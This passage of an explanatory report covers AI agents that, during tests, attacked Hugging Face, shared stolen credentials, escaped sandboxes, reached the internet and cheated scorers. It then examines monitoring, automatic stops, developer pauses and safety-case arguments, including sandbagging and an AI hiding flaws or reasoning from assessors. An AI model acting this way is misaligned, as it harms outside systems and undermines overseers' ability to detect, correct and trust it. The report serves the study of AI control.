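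AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed it on July 28, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

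### Alignment or security?

Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as failures of *alignment*, the match between what a system aims for and what its developers want. They expect the problem to worsen as more capable agents learn to hide their reasoning. Many security practitioners blame companies for leaving out basic precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will require further research.

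The security practitioners have strong evidence. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

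These results may overstate how well the precautions work, because OpenAI designed the precautions after studying the attack, and its monitoring may do worse on a new one. A hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, would still leave seven. Alerts also don't stop an attack by themselves. On June 27, staff traced an alert to the right test but let it continue.

Basic precautions also wouldn't have made the sandbox secure. OpenAI had tested it before the agents found new flaws in it. By late August the company was strengthening its defences, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that another research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company then had its strongest models attack the improved barriers, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new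 paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks.

The alignment explanation also fits many of the facts. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that the training had rewarded some of it.

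AISI's figures suggest that the choice of model matters as well as the safeguards. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or 3%, though both had internet access and no hacking filters. The numbers are small, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond its task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

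It is harder to judge whether alignment will worsen with capability. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The July attack is evidence that agents cheat, but not that they hide their reasoning. But if a more capable agent hid its reasoning, the monitors that exposed these agents might not detect its cheating.

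Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent's intent is relevant to how developers should train their models, but Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whatever that intent was.

Kapoor and Narayanan's position fits the evidence best. Monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere could have exposed the attack early, while the company's barriers kept failing even after it improved them. The June 27 decision to let the test continue also supports their call for companies to change how they are run. Their view that extra money is better spent on control than on alignment has weaker support. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that better training might prevent many attacks from starting, leaving fewer for barriers to stop.

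When the two incidents happened, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In August OpenAI paused some of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

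OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop is a better rule than asking staff to judge how serious each case is, because it would have applied in May, when the agents' internet use still seemed merely curious.

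OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if this system breaks down, so an attacker can't keep them running just by disabling it.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the model. Under the procedure OpenAI published in August, staff should be notified within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something. For the most severe alerts, they then have another 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. The whole process could take just over an hour. In July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's stolen credentials 26 minutes after they first got into its systems. An hour's delay is therefore acceptable only if the monitors detect an attack while the agents are still preparing it.

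Anthropic delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the time is mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

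The delay does little to slow AI progress as a whole, because Anthropic is delaying only one training run while its other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a forecasting model's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, which he considers slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. He estimates that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of very rapid progress.

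But the estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic also gets six weeks to strengthen its defences before it starts training the model they have to contain. The benefit of those weeks depends on what its engineers fix by January.

### What a safety case can rest on

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally as thorough as a safety case. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. AI developers also lack the decades of accident records that aircraft engineers can use, and the AI system itself may search for mistakes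 in their argument.

A developer's argument that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm is weakest for the models that worry overseers most. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the ability or may be holding back, and assessors who are worse at hacking than the model could have trouble telling which. Testing a model's abilities can also be dangerous, since both July incidents happened during such tests.

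Another possible argument is that the model could cause harm but wouldn't. The evidence would be its behaviour in tests and its written reasoning. However, AISI couldn't be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. If assessors can't tell whether a model thinks it is in a test, they can't be sure that its good behaviour will continue outside one.

Or the developer could argue that the barrier would hold even if the model attacked it. Assessors who can't judge this themselves can have an equally capable AI try to break out, as OpenAI did. Each escape reveals a flaw to fix. When the escapes stop, a flaw may still remain, as it may in a cipher that cryptographers have failed to break. The attacking AI might also conceal a flaw it had found. Assessors can plant flaws to see whether it reports them, but it might report those and still conceal others.

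The safest claims are those assessors can check without matching the model's abilities. An inspector can confirm that no cable or radio link connects a training computer to the outside world. A proof checker can verify the small program that separates one task from another. Engineers can cut the power and confirm that the model stops. A safety case built from such facts has to assume much less about what the model can't do, but it still depends on the inspector being thorough and on the proof describing the real machine.

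This kind of case covers a model only while it stays isolated. Once staff use it, its code runs on other computers and its arguments reach people who may believe them. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In these reviews, assessors have to rely much more on tests of the model's abilities and intentions.

Outside investigators also depend on what the developer lets them see. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research could investigate. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study the models' training data, which would let them test a company's explanation themselves.

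Lifland thinks disputed judgments about risk are unavoidable given the current state of the science. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than let each model proceed once it has a good enough safety case. Inspectors could verify this limit by measuring how much computing power a company uses, without judging a model that may be more capable than they are. The limit would give overseers more time, but they would still have to decide whether the next model was safe to run.
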